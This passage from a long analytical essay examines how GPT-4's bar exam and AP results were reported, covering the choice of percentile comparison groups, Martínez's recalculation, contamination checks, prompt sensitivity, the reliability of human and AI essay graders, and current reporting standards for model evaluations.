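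Casetext had a much clearer interest in the outcome than the contractors who graded exams for OpenAI did, but its team documented its work far better. OpenAI published only totals and percentages for the contractors' marks, so outsiders cannot check the marking.

In this case, the test with the greater conflict of interest is also the one that outsiders can check more easily.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

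OpenAI's report described the testing procedure fairly thoroughly. It listed the sources of the exam papers, the dates of the model versions, the prompts, the settings that control randomness, and the share of each exam that appeared in the training data. It also named all four people who ran the bar exam.

The report gave much less information about the people who did the grading. It did not name the contractors, which is reasonable, since they may have wanted privacy. But without identifying them, it could have reported how many people marked each essay, how closely they agreed, how much they were paid and whether they knew that a machine had written the answers. The report mentioned Casetext twice, both times as a collaborator and without mentioning CoCounsel.

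OpenAI reported the bar exam in the least detail. It gave separate multiple-choice and written results for the AP exams but only one combined figure for the bar, so readers could not see that the written score was weaker. The table containing that figure also lists the bar exam as having 400 questions, but the exam has 208, and 400 is the maximum score.

OpenAI also gave no source for the most widely quoted number in the release, the claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile. It cited score distributions for other exams, but Martínez checked the references and found nothing about the bar. The most likely origin is a footnote in an early draft of the bar paper that mentions a percentile chart "generally available online" without identifying it.

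### From "simulated" to "passed the bar"

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had passed "a simulated bar exam". The testers left "simulated" out of the title of their paper, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, and most journalists soon dropped the word too.

Press offices made stronger claims. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, said the result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Casetext and CodeX announced "a watershed moment". Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* repeated that phrase and put the model in the 90th percentile, although the draft paper had said only that the model was "approaching" that level.

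News outlets then based their reports on these announcements. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) relied on Casetext's statement. The ABA Journal reported that GPT-4 took "all sections of the July 2022 bar exam", but only the written half came from that sitting. Martínez cites a *Forbes* headline stating that GPT-4 beat 90% of "lawyers trying to pass the bar".

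A year later, some accounts no longer mentioned the outside testers. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, wrote that OpenAI had announced a 90th-percentile score "on the bar exam". Although the article was sceptical and covered Martínez's criticisms, it did not mention that the exam was simulated or who ran the simulation.

"Simulated" meant that no state examiner marked the answers, not that the questions were fake. The score was the testers' estimate of what examiners would have given. A student who takes a practice paper at home and marks the essays with a friend might reasonably think they would have passed the bar, but would not claim to have passed it.

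### What reporting standards ask for now

Reporting guidance has improved a good deal since 2023, though none of the three documents below binds a developer.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models. They drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. The checklist covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but they note that much of it applies in other fields. When people grade the answers, the report should describe who the graders were, how they worked and how closely they agreed. It should also give the exact version of the model, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and how the developer recruited any people used for comparison.

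The reporting of GPT-4's exam results would do well on the checklist's items about model versions and prompting but badly on those about graders. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of a weapons test, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that they then show the details to an independent body that can vouch for them. Those reasons hardly apply to details of how AP history essays were graded.

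The checklist has no separate item for who paid the graders or who could block publication. Under the Canadian guidance from ISED, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer, which partly fills this gap. They should also publish the instructions they gave human graders and include a confidence interval with almost every score. In the guidance's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, the range to expect on similar sets of questions.

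By the same method, GPT-4's score of 75.7% on 200 multiple-choice bar questions has an interval of about 69% to 81%. Katz and colleagues put the average for human candidates at 68%. GPT-4 was probably better than the average candidate on such questions, but the size of its lead is less certain than the two percentages alone suggest.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers tests that software grades automatically. Under it, evaluators should record every change they make to the prompts, why they made it and how it affected the results, and compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample. The guidance excludes the interpretation of results and expert assessment of professional work, so it would not apply to a bar exam that lawyers graded by hand. It would be relevant if an evaluator repeated the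 exam with an AI grader.

### How well current reports comply

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt or the randomness setting. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

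These figures come from public databases that cover many minor models, so they may understate what the leading developers disclose in their own documents. Still, OpenAI's 2023 report looks better by comparison because it included prompts and settings that most database entries lack, even though it left out important facts about its graders.

Practice remains uneven, as two of METR's 2026 accounts show. Its account of GPT-5.6 Sol handles model versions, uncertainty and disclosure of the developer's power over the text well.

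METR's summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 also meets the Canadian request to explain the relationship, but readers could assess Anthropic's edits only if METR published its draft alongside the final version.

### What a reader needs to know

Some missing facts matter more than others. If the testers publish the model's answers, another expert can grade them again, and the original graders' identities become less important. Nothing comparable can make up for a test that the developer ran and never mentioned. Before crediting a score that a contractor produced or graded, a reader should look for these facts:

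- who chose the questions, and whether they did so before seeing any results
- which version of the model answered, and whether the same version answered every part
- how many times the model tried each question, and which attempt the graders saw
- how many people graded each answer, what qualified them, and whether they knew a machine had written it
- what rubric they used and how closely they agreed
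- who paid the testers and graders, and whether any of them sells a product that uses the model
- whether the developer could edit or block the report, and whether it ran other tests that it did not publish
- the score on each part of the exam, with a range of uncertainty
- the source of any percentile, including which candidates it covers
- where to find the model's answers and the marks they received

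## From exam score to percentile

OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 at about the 90th percentile. Martínez estimates that the same score falls at about the 68th percentile among one July's candidates, the 62nd among first-time takers, and the 45th among those who passed on their first attempt. The table gives his estimates for the whole exam and for each half. He uses a multiple-choice score of 158, one point above the testers' figure, so their total is 297 rather than 298.

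| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February 2019 | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

### The February chart

When OpenAI released GPT-4, NCBE did not publish percentiles for the UBE, so people used charts that Illinois had published for its own, similar exam before it adopted the UBE in July 2019. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the February 2019 chart as the source of GPT-4's reported 90th percentile. That chart puts a score of 290 at the 85th percentile and 300 at the 90th, while the July 2018 chart puts 300 at the 70th.

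The difference between February and July percentiles was easy to overlook. JD Advising's *UBE Percentiles*, a page from a bar-preparation company, offers an Illinois chart as the best available substitute and says the numbers "do not change drastically between administrations". It puts a score of 260 at the 44th percentile, which matches the February chart, but in July the same score was at the 27th. A careful reader could still have found the problem four years before GPT-4. MBE Tutorial's *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a tutor's blog post, pointed out that a multiple-choice score of 140 was at the 49th percentile in July 2018 and the 73rd the following February.

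The February and July sittings attract different people because many February candidates are repeating the exam after failing in July. Repeaters made up 56% of candidates in February 2022 and 19% in July 2022, according to *2022 Statistics Snapshot* (2023) in NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* (2026) reports that their share had reached 71% by February 2026.

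February's first-timers also do worse than July's, so repeaters don't fully explain the gap. In Illinois in 2025, 53% of first-timers passed in February and 84% in July, according to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026). Some of the February first-timers may have already failed in another state, since these figures count only attempts in Illinois.

OpenAI handled a similar problem better on two mathematics contests. The organisers had not yet published percentiles for 2022, so OpenAI used two official score distributions from 2021 and reported the full range of percentiles they gave. If it had done the same with the two Illinois charts, it would have put GPT-4 between the 68th and 90th percentiles.

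OpenAI also put GPT-3.5, which scored 213, at about the 10th percentile. Even on the February chart, a score of 220 is only at the 5th percentile, and Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers. By his estimates, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 60 percentile points instead of 80, which is still a very large jump between successive models.

### Martínez's calculation

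Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates nationwide, but NCBE had not published the distribution of their scores. He therefore estimated it by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Such a curve depends only on the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. About 68% of scores fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

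NCBE published the mean multiple-choice score for first-time test-takers, 143.8. Written scores are on the same scale, so Martínez used 143.8 for the written half too, which gives a mean total of 287.6.

He worked out the standard deviation from New York, which has the most candidates. If 27% of candidates fail with a pass mark of 266, then 266 must be at the 27th percentile, and only one width of bell curve with a mean of 287.6 puts it there. The formula is:

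σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x the pass mark, μ the mean, and z the number of standard deviations between the mean and the pass mark. Martínez's paper gives neither the New York pass rate nor the resulting σ, but his percentile of 62 implies a σ of about 34, and his other percentiles fit 35 slightly better. With a σ of 35, z is (266 − 287.6) / 35, or about −0.62, so about 27% of New York's first-timers would fail. This is plausible because 28% of first-timers failed nationally in 2022.

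GPT-4's percentile among first-timers follows directly:

(298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30

In a normal distribution, about 62% of people score below a point 0.30 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4 is therefore at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of 1,000 first-time test-takers, this curve puts 617 below GPT-4's score of 298 and 308 below 270. Removing those 308 leaves 692 who passed, and GPT-4 outscored 309 of them, or 45%.

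The paper's results section gives this 45th percentile, but the abstract has the 48th, which is probably left over from an earlier version. The abstract of Martínez's 2023 working paper gives the 48th alongside the 63rd percentile among first-timers, and at that stage he estimated the standard deviation from Illinois data. With the same mean, the 63rd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 31, which produces the 48th percentile among those who passed. He later changed the method and seems to have updated only one of the two numbers in the abstract.

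The same method works for each half of the exam. Martínez calculated the standard deviation from published July multiple-choice scores, and his results imply a value of about 17.7.

- **Multiple choice:** (158 − 143.8) / 17.7 = 0.80, which is the 79th percentile.
- **Written parts:** (140 − 143.8) / 17.7 = −0.21, which is the 41st or 42nd percentile (the paper gives both).

So GPT-4 did well on multiple choice and slightly below average on the written half, a difference that the combined percentile hides.

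Among people who passed, the gap widens, with GPT-4 at the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on the written half. These two figures are the least reliable in the paper, because Martínez assumed that everyone who passed scored at least 135 on each half. Real candidates can pass with 130 on the essays if they make up for it on multiple choice. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but expects the errors in the two halves to balance, which they probably don't quite do. If the correlation between the halves is 0.8, for example, the written figure rises to about the 18th percentile, while the multiple-choice figure hardly moves. GPT-4's written answers would still rank well below those of most people who passed.

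### How well the assumptions hold up

The mean of 143.8 for first-time takers looks right. Martínez cites estimates that 23% of July candidates are repeaters and that they score 16 points lower on multiple choice. Including them would bring the overall July mean down to about 140.1, close to the actual July 2022 mean of 140.3 reported in The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*.

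The bell curve also fits reasonably well near the middle. The median in July 2022 was 140.7, almost the same as the mean, so the scores were roughly symmetrical. The lowest score was much further from the mean than the highest, which would matter for a model near the bottom but makes little difference for one just above average.

Martínez's standard deviation of 34 or 35 is less convincing because it looks slightly too high. For all July candidates in 2022, the standard deviation on multiple choice was 17.0. If the written half has the same spread, the standard deviation of the total can be at most 34, and it reaches 34 only if every candidate does equally well on both halves. With a correlation of 0.8 between the halves, it would be about 32. Using 32 would put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed. The error barely matters because GPT-4's score is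 close to the mean, where the width of the curve has little effect on rank.

His estimate for first-timers also agrees with the Illinois chart for July. Suppose 770 of 1,000 July candidates are first-timers and 230 are repeaters, whose scores average 16 points lower on each half of the exam but have the same spread. About 475 of the first-timers and 204 of the repeaters would score below 298. That total of 679 puts 298 at the 68th percentile, as the Illinois chart does.

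The national figures for 2022 suggest that Illinois was not unusual. Doubling the multiple-choice means and standard deviations gives a rough distribution for the whole exam, which puts GPT-4's 298 at about the 86th percentile in February and the 70th in July. More recent July candidates seem to have been stronger. NCBE's figures for 2025 put 290 at about the 51st percentile in July, compared with the 59th on the old Illinois chart, so 298 would now be at roughly the 60th.

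### The testers' reply

Katz and Bommarito rejected the critique. They told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, who they said had probably learned more at law school than later ones. They cited only anecdotal evidence for this difference. They agreed with Martínez that any conversion was difficult without published score distributions.

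Neither reason concerns the difference between February and July, and neither could plausibly make up for it. With a standard deviation of 34, a score of 298 would reach the 90th percentile in July only if the average candidate scored about 254, but the July 2022 average was about 281. On the Illinois July chart, the 90th percentile is a score of 320. To reach it, GPT-4 would have needed 22 more points on the written half, or an average mark of about 4.9 out of 6 instead of 4.2.

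The top-10% figure is correct for the Illinois candidates of February 2019, but OpenAI didn't mention that group when it wrote that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% "of test takers". Hardly any reader would have taken that to mean a group in which most people had already failed the exam at least once. In the main results of their final paper, Katz and colleagues avoid the need for a percentile by comparing GPT-4's score of 297 with the states' pass marks, which were then between 260 and 273.

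Later accounts confused the groups in other ways. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that GPT-4 ranked in the 48th percentile among first-timers, but Martínez gave that figure for people who had passed. Even *AI and the Bar Exam* (Oranje, 2023), published in NCBE's magazine, applied the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice part alone.

### AP grades

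AP percentiles have a clear comparison group because the College Board publishes official distributions, but each grade covers a wide band of percentiles. GPT-4 received a 5 in nine of the 15 AP subjects OpenAI tested, a 4 in four and a 2 in two. The table shows some of the percentile bands OpenAI reported.

| AP exam | GPT-4's grade | Percentile band |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Science | 5 | 91st–100th |
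| Biology | 5 | 85th–100th |
| Microeconomics | 5 | 82nd–100th |
| Chemistry | 4 | 71st–88th |
| Calculus BC | 4 | 43rd–59th |
| English Language | 2 | 14th–44th |
| English Literature | 2 | 8th–22nd |

In AP Biology, a 5 covers the 85th to the 100th percentile, from students who barely earned it to those who answered everything perfectly, so the grade doesn't show where in that range GPT-4 falls. OpenAI's chart uses the bottom of each range, a choice OpenAI describes as conservative. GPT-4's Biology result therefore appears as the 85th percentile, lower than its bar exam result, even though 5 is the highest grade possible. This makes the chart a poor guide to which exams GPT-4 did best on.

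GPT-4 scored a 4 on both AP Chemistry and AP Calculus BC. That score put it above at least 71% of candidates in Chemistry but close to the middle in Calculus BC, because a 5 is much more common there.

Wide bands can hide progress or exaggerate it. GPT-3.5 had already received a 5 in Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, so GPT-4 could not improve on those grades however much better its answers were. In US History, by contrast, GPT-4 received a 4 without the exam's images and a 5 with them, which moved it from the 74th–89th percentile band to the 89th–100th. OpenAI used the same written answers for both results, so the whole difference came from the multiple-choice section, where a few questions may have been enough to change the grade.

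The conversion from marks to grades adds some uncertainty. OpenAI combined the multiple-choice and written marks using score calculators from a public study site. The calculators drew on official scoring guidelines from 2019 and 2020, but the written questions came from the 2022 exams. Suppose the calculator required 70 marks out of 100 for a 5 in Biology and the real cutoff was 73. A model with 71 marks would get a 5 from the calculator but a 4 from the College Board, and its percentile band would drop from 85th–100th to 62nd–85th. A model with 90 marks would get a 5 either way, so errors in the calculators' cutoffs matter only for scores close to a cutoff.

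They are unlikely to explain GPT-4's 2s in English. It got a 5 in US History, which also requires essays that graders mark partly for their writing. So GPT-4 could write well enough for some essay exams, and its weakness in English must have been more specific.

GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam seems hard to reconcile with its 2 in AP English, but its score on the written half alone, at the 42nd percentile of first-time takers, is easier to believe. The comparison is imperfect because the bar exam measured GPT-4 against law graduates and AP English measured it against high-school students. GPT-4's bar essays also scored much higher than GPT-3.5's, while its AP English grades were no higher, which is one reason to question the marks the bar essays received.

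### Choosing a comparison group

GPT-4's score of 298 on the bar exam was above every state's pass mark, so we can tell that it would have passed without knowing its percentile or how other candidates scored.

First-time candidates are the best group for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, and GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile among them. Using all July candidates is acceptable if the report identifies them as the comparison group. February candidates are suitable only for claims about that group, and few people would have a reason to make such claims.

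As Martínez told Alexander, a comparison with new lawyers should include only people who passed. His 45th percentile is slightly low because it leaves out lawyers who failed at first and passed later. The Illinois chart for July 2018 includes repeaters, so it can be used for a rough correction. On that chart, 37% of candidates scored below 270 and 68% scored below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 would therefore have beaten 31 of every 63 people who reached 270, or 49%, which puts it at about the middle of the group.

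This comparison can also mislead. Removing everyone who failed puts a score of exactly 270 at the 0th percentile, but a person with that score can still become a lawyer in most UBE states. A low percentile within this group therefore doesn't mean that a score fell short of the licensing standard. The group also consists of people who had just spent weeks preparing for the exam. Experienced lawyers don't normally retake it, so nobody knows how GPT-4's score would compare with theirs.

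Scaled scores are better than percentiles for measuring progress from one model to the next, because the same gain in score can raise a stronger model's percentile by much less. On Martínez's curve, going from 290 to 300 moves a model up 11 percentile points, but going from 340 to 350 moves it up only 3.

An AP grade is enough to support a claim that a model would earn college credit. A claim that the model outperformed most students also requires the subject and the grade's full percentile band, since a 4 in Calculus BC, for example, does not establish that.

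Official percentiles for bar exams are easier to find than they were in 2023. Besides NCBE's 2025 figures, the State Bar of California's *General Bar Examination Score Percentile Table* (2025) covers the state's July exam. It lists scores with and without the bonus points some candidates earned by taking part in an experimental session. At the 30th percentile, the score is 1297 without the bonus and 1300 with it. An evaluator who gives a model the California exam can therefore state which sitting, group of candidates and scoring rule each reported percentile is based on.

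## Whether the exam score itself is sound

A percentile can't be more accurate than the score it is based on. GPT-4's 298 on the bar exam would be too high if the model had seen the questions during training or if the graders were generous. The score might also have been different with another prompt or under conditions closer to the real exam.

### OpenAI's contamination check

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for the questions on every exam in its results table. It first removed everything except letters and numbers from the questions and the training text. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training text. OpenAI recalculated each score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

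The check flagged none of the questions on the bar exam, 39% of those on the LSAT (the admission test for American law schools) and 92% of those on AP English Literature. The table shows how GPT-4 did on flagged and unflagged multiple-choice questions in four tests, including a self-assessment programme for doctors.

| Test | Flagged questions | Correct on flagged | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
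| Doctors' self-assessment | 200 of 1,080 | 73% | 75% |
| LSAT | 39 of 100 | 64% | 84% |
| AP World History | 15 of 55 | 100% | 93% |
| AP English Literature | 45 of 55 | 76% | 60% |

If GPT-4 had been reciting answers, it should have done better on the flagged questions than on the rest. It did much worse on them in the LSAT and slightly worse in the medical test, which is by far the largest sample. It did better on them in AP English Literature, but only ten of that exam's questions were unflagged. Many of the exam's flags may also be wrong, because it reprints literary passages and the training data could have included a passage without the question. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

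That conclusion assumes that the unflagged questions were new to the model, which the check can't guarantee. Suppose a bar question begins "A driver sued a railroad after a collision at a crossing", and a student's website has "After a train hit her car, a woman brought a claim against the rail company". The facts are the same, and the website may also explain the right answer, but the two versions don't share a string of 50 characters.

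OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. If typing errors affect one character in every 100 in an online copy of a question, a 50-character string has about a 40% chance of containing an error, so all three strings will miss the copy about one time in 16. The program also did not check the answers, so it would have missed a page that gave the answers without the questions.

The bar exam's multiple-choice questions were more likely to be in GPT-4's training data than the essays and practical tasks were. The essays and tasks came from July 2022, and OpenAI said most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier sittings, so people had had more time to discuss them online. Suppose the training data included paraphrases of 20 of the 200 questions, and GPT-4 got all 20 right for that reason. It would then have answered only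 73% of the other 180 correctly, compared with 75.7% overall, and its scaled score would be about 4 points too high. Correcting for this could change its rank among human candidates, but it would still have passed.

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check, because it requires the training data. OpenAI withheld all details of how it had assembled the data, citing competition and safety. Even Katz and colleagues, who tested the model on the bar exam, had to rely on OpenAI's search. OpenAI searched only the data from the first and largest stage of training. It considered contamination in the later stage unlikely because that dataset was much smaller.

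### Exams published after training

Outsiders can test for contamination without seeing the training data by comparing a model's scores on exams published before and after its training. If the model was relying on leaked questions, it should do worse on the newer exams.

The most direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from exams for doctors and dentists in Poland. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared models' scores on successive editions of the exams and found no consistent drop on editions released after the models were trained. In several cases, models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 results were not unusual either.

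A Polish law exam gives weaker evidence of a small drop. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Without access to legal texts, the models averaged 71.1% on 249 questions from past exams and 66.7% on the 50 questions of the 2025 exam, which nobody on the team had seen. The examiners told the team that the difficulty had changed, which may explain the drop. With only 50 new questions, chance could also explain it.

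Differences in difficulty between questions can easily be larger than any effect of contamination. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, grouped questions by whether their source was older or newer than each model's training data. GPT-5.2 scored 51.0% on the older group and 72.6% on the newer one. Not having seen a question doesn't help a model, so the newer questions were probably easier for it. The newer groups were also very small for the latest models, with only three questions for GPT-5.4.

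Contamination has a much clearer effect on forecasting questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 such questions, then on 94 about events too recent to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, while the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Some of these changes may be noise, but a large effect is plausible because a single news report can reveal the answer to a forecasting question. By contrast, a model that was never trained on a particular law or medical question may still have learned the answer from textbooks.

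In a before-and-after comparison, a model's release date is a safer dividing line than its stated "knowledge cutoff". Developers usually give the cutoff for the first stage of training but may add newer material later. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a stated cutoff of January 2025 and came out in February 2026. The International Physics Olympiad took place in July 2025, so its problems could have been in the later training data.

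Keeping exam questions behind a paywall does not fully prevent them from reaching a model's training data. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) used fairly new, paid practice exams for a qualification in investment analysis, but could not rule out that people had paraphrased or discussed the questions online. Writing new questions is the most reliable protection.

The medical results make it unlikely that leaked exam papers explain most of the high scores on professional exams. But they can't rule out that leaks added a few points, because exam papers vary in difficulty by at least that much.

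### How much the prompt changes the score

Martínez reran the multiple-choice half of the bar exam and got almost the same accuracy as the original test (75.6% against 75.7%). The original testers made 18 runs, three for each combination of two prompts and three settings for the randomness of the answers. Martínez bought the official questions and made 50 runs with the same two prompts and five randomness settings. Neither the choice between the two prompts nor the randomness setting made a significant difference.

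The 95% confidence interval for the new average is narrow, from 74.7% to 76.4%, because it is based on 10,000 answers, but all of them were to the same 200 questions. The interval shows that the result is repeatable on those questions, and GPT-4's score on a different set of bar exam questions could easily fall outside it.

Both of the original prompts gave GPT-4 some help by telling it to respond as if it were taking the bar exam, asking it to rank its three best answers and showing it how to lay them out. Martínez therefore tried two other approaches, with five runs of each. One prompt was only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and the choices. The other used the best settings from the earlier runs and added several sample questions with worked answers.

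| Prompt | Correct answers | Scaled multiple-choice score | Total, with 140 for the written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 70.9% | about 150 | about 290 |
| Original testers' prompts | 75.7% | 157 or 158 | 297 or 298 |
| Worked examples | 79.5% | about 164 | about 304 |

GPT-4 answers about 17 more of the 200 multiple-choice questions correctly when given worked examples than when given the bare request, a difference of 14 scaled points. It passes with any of these prompts if its written score stays at 140. But Martínez estimates that the change of prompt moves it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice.

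GPT-4's score of 298 therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, and a reader needs to know both. The bare request is closer to what most people would type, so its score better indicates the results they would get. The prompt with worked examples is closer to what a company might build into a legal product. It is also arguably fairer for comparing the model with human candidates, who practise on sample questions for weeks. An evaluator who must choose one headline score should use the prompt that fits the claim and also report the range.

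Differences in prompting also make the exam scores in OpenAI's table harder to compare. OpenAI showed worked answers to GPT-4 before the multiple-choice questions on its other exams, but the bar exam team did not. With OpenAI's method, GPT-4's bar score would probably have been a few points higher.

An evaluator who tunes a system on past exams can overestimate its ability. Karp and colleagues tried several ways of letting their models search Polish legal texts. The most elaborate search system raised GPT-4.1's score on past exams from 77.9% to 88.4%, so they used it for the 2025 exam. It scored 74%, only two points more than GPT-4.1 without legal texts. A simpler search system they had passed over later scored 84% on the same exam. Harder questions and chance may account for part of the drop from 88% to 74%. Still, a developer that published only its best result on past exams would have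 claimed 88% for a system that scored 74% on the 2025 exam.

### How the graders marked GPT-4's essays

The written half of the bar score is less reliable than the multiple-choice half because the testers did not follow the bar examiners' procedure. The table lists the differences Martínez identified.

| | State bar examiners | GPT-4 study |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A point sheet for each question, plus guidelines for assigning essay marks | None reported; the graders compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers |
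| Graders | People trained to grade the bar exam | Authors of the study who were lawyers, with no reported training in bar grading |
| Consistency | Graders mark the same 30 essays of varying quality and compare results | No such exercise reported |
| Blind marking | Yes, including for the 30 practice essays | Not at first; other lawyers later marked blinded samples |

The 30 practice essays are meant to make graders apply the same standard. Each grader ranks them from best to worst, without knowing who wrote them, and then marks them. If one grader gives an essay a 5 and another gives it a 3, they can find out why before marking real candidates' essays.

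The sample answers that the GPT-4 graders used can't show what mark an essay deserves, because nobody outside the examining board knows what marks the samples got. They came from candidates who passed in Maryland, and the state's examiners describe them as neither average nor necessarily perfect. If GPT-4's essay was exactly as good as the sample, it would deserve a 4 if the sample got a 4, and a 6 if the sample got a 6. An error of one mark out of 6 on every task would change the written score by more than 30 points.

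The later blind check is somewhat reassuring. Katz and colleagues gave samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own, so there is no sign that Katz's team favoured GPT-4, even though two of its members worked for a company whose product used it. However, the independent lawyers don't seem to have had a rubric or training either, and they may have been too generous in the same way. Hiding that a machine wrote an essay is also difficult. Katz told Molander that the one clear giveaway in GPT-4's essays was their near-perfect grammar and lack of typing errors. A blinded grader might have guessed from this that a machine wrote them, or simply been impressed.

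Katz and colleagues replied that using official sample answers and more than one reviewer made it unlikely that marking errors accounted for the pass. Katz also told Molander that the strong multiple-choice result left a lot of room for error on the rest of the exam. Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly inaccurate to undo the pass.

The reply holds for GPT-4's pass but not for its exact score. Two competent lawyers could easily disagree by a quarter of a mark on a task. If the graders were too generous by about that much on every task, the written score would fall by roughly 9 points, from 140 to 131. Martínez calculates that this would lower GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on the written half.

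### How far trained examiners disagree

Even official examiners can give the same essay very different marks. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock Thai bar exam taken by 42 people preparing for the real exam and eight AI models. The examiners wrote three new essay questions for it, so the models could not have seen them. The researchers copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets and did not tell the examiners that any of the candidates were machines.

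The models did about as well as the people, averaging 13.1 out of 30 compared with 12.0 for the people. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best human. The paper's table of scores shows that three of the eight models reached the usual pass mark of 15, although the text gives the number as two. Of the 42 people, 15 reached it.

All three examiners then marked the same 15 answers independently, and so did 26 AI models. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules and a correct answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.36 among the human examiners and 0.77 among three leading AI models that the researchers had picked in advance for closer study.

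Nearly all of that gap came from three answers to one question. Each reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the deciding section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, the examiners agreed to a similar degree on answers from people (0.73) and from AI models (0.79).

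One such disagreement can decide whether a candidate passes. A candidate who scored 6 on each of the other two questions would total 20 if a lenient examiner gave the third answer an 8, but 13 if the strict examiner gave it a 1.

The AI graders' greater agreement does not prove that they were more accurate. Of the 26 models, 22 roughly agreed with the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one. If the strict reading of the rules is the better one, almost all the models were wrong in the same way. An evaluator who used several of them would get very consistent marks and might never learn that a qualified examiner would have failed the answer.

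The agreement figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 answers, and the 95% interval for the human examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The researchers also left out practice marking so they could observe the examiners' natural differences. American bar examiners, who first compare their marks on 30 essays, should therefore agree more closely. But the GPT-4 graders did not report any practice marking either, so the Thai result is a reasonable warning that another pair of equally qualified lawyers might have given GPT-4's essays noticeably different marks.

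### AI models as graders

An AI grader can also be far too generous. For the written part of the National Appeal Chamber exam, Karp and colleagues had three models each write a judgment in an invented dispute. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
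|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three models, but GPT-4o's scores would have passed them all comfortably. GPT-4o's scores also barely reflected how much worse Bielik's judgment was than the other two. The committee called it an outline without real legal argument, but GPT-4o scored it only five points below the best.

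The two sets of marks differed most on the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The committee gave every model zero because the models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions or had only repeated those in the question, while GPT-4o gave each model 28. The marks for language were much closer. The committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each model 8. GPT-4o evidently gave high marks to text that looked like a judgment. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked convincing to them too until they checked the reasoning.

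The committee's comments suggest that it knew machines had written the judgments, which could have made it grade more harshly. Harsher grading can hardly explain a gap of 51 to 77 points, though, and citing a provision that doesn't exist is an error whoever wrote the judgment.

The Polish study tested one AI grader on three judgments, and that grader, GPT-4o, is now an old model. The newer graders in the Thai study came much closer to the human examiners, at least the lenient ones. But an AI grader that is reliable on one exam may not be reliable on another, so the sensible precaution is to have qualified people mark a sample of the same answers and to publish both sets of marks. The sample should include some bad answers, because GPT-4o failed most clearly on the worst one.

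### Keeping to the real exam's format and rules

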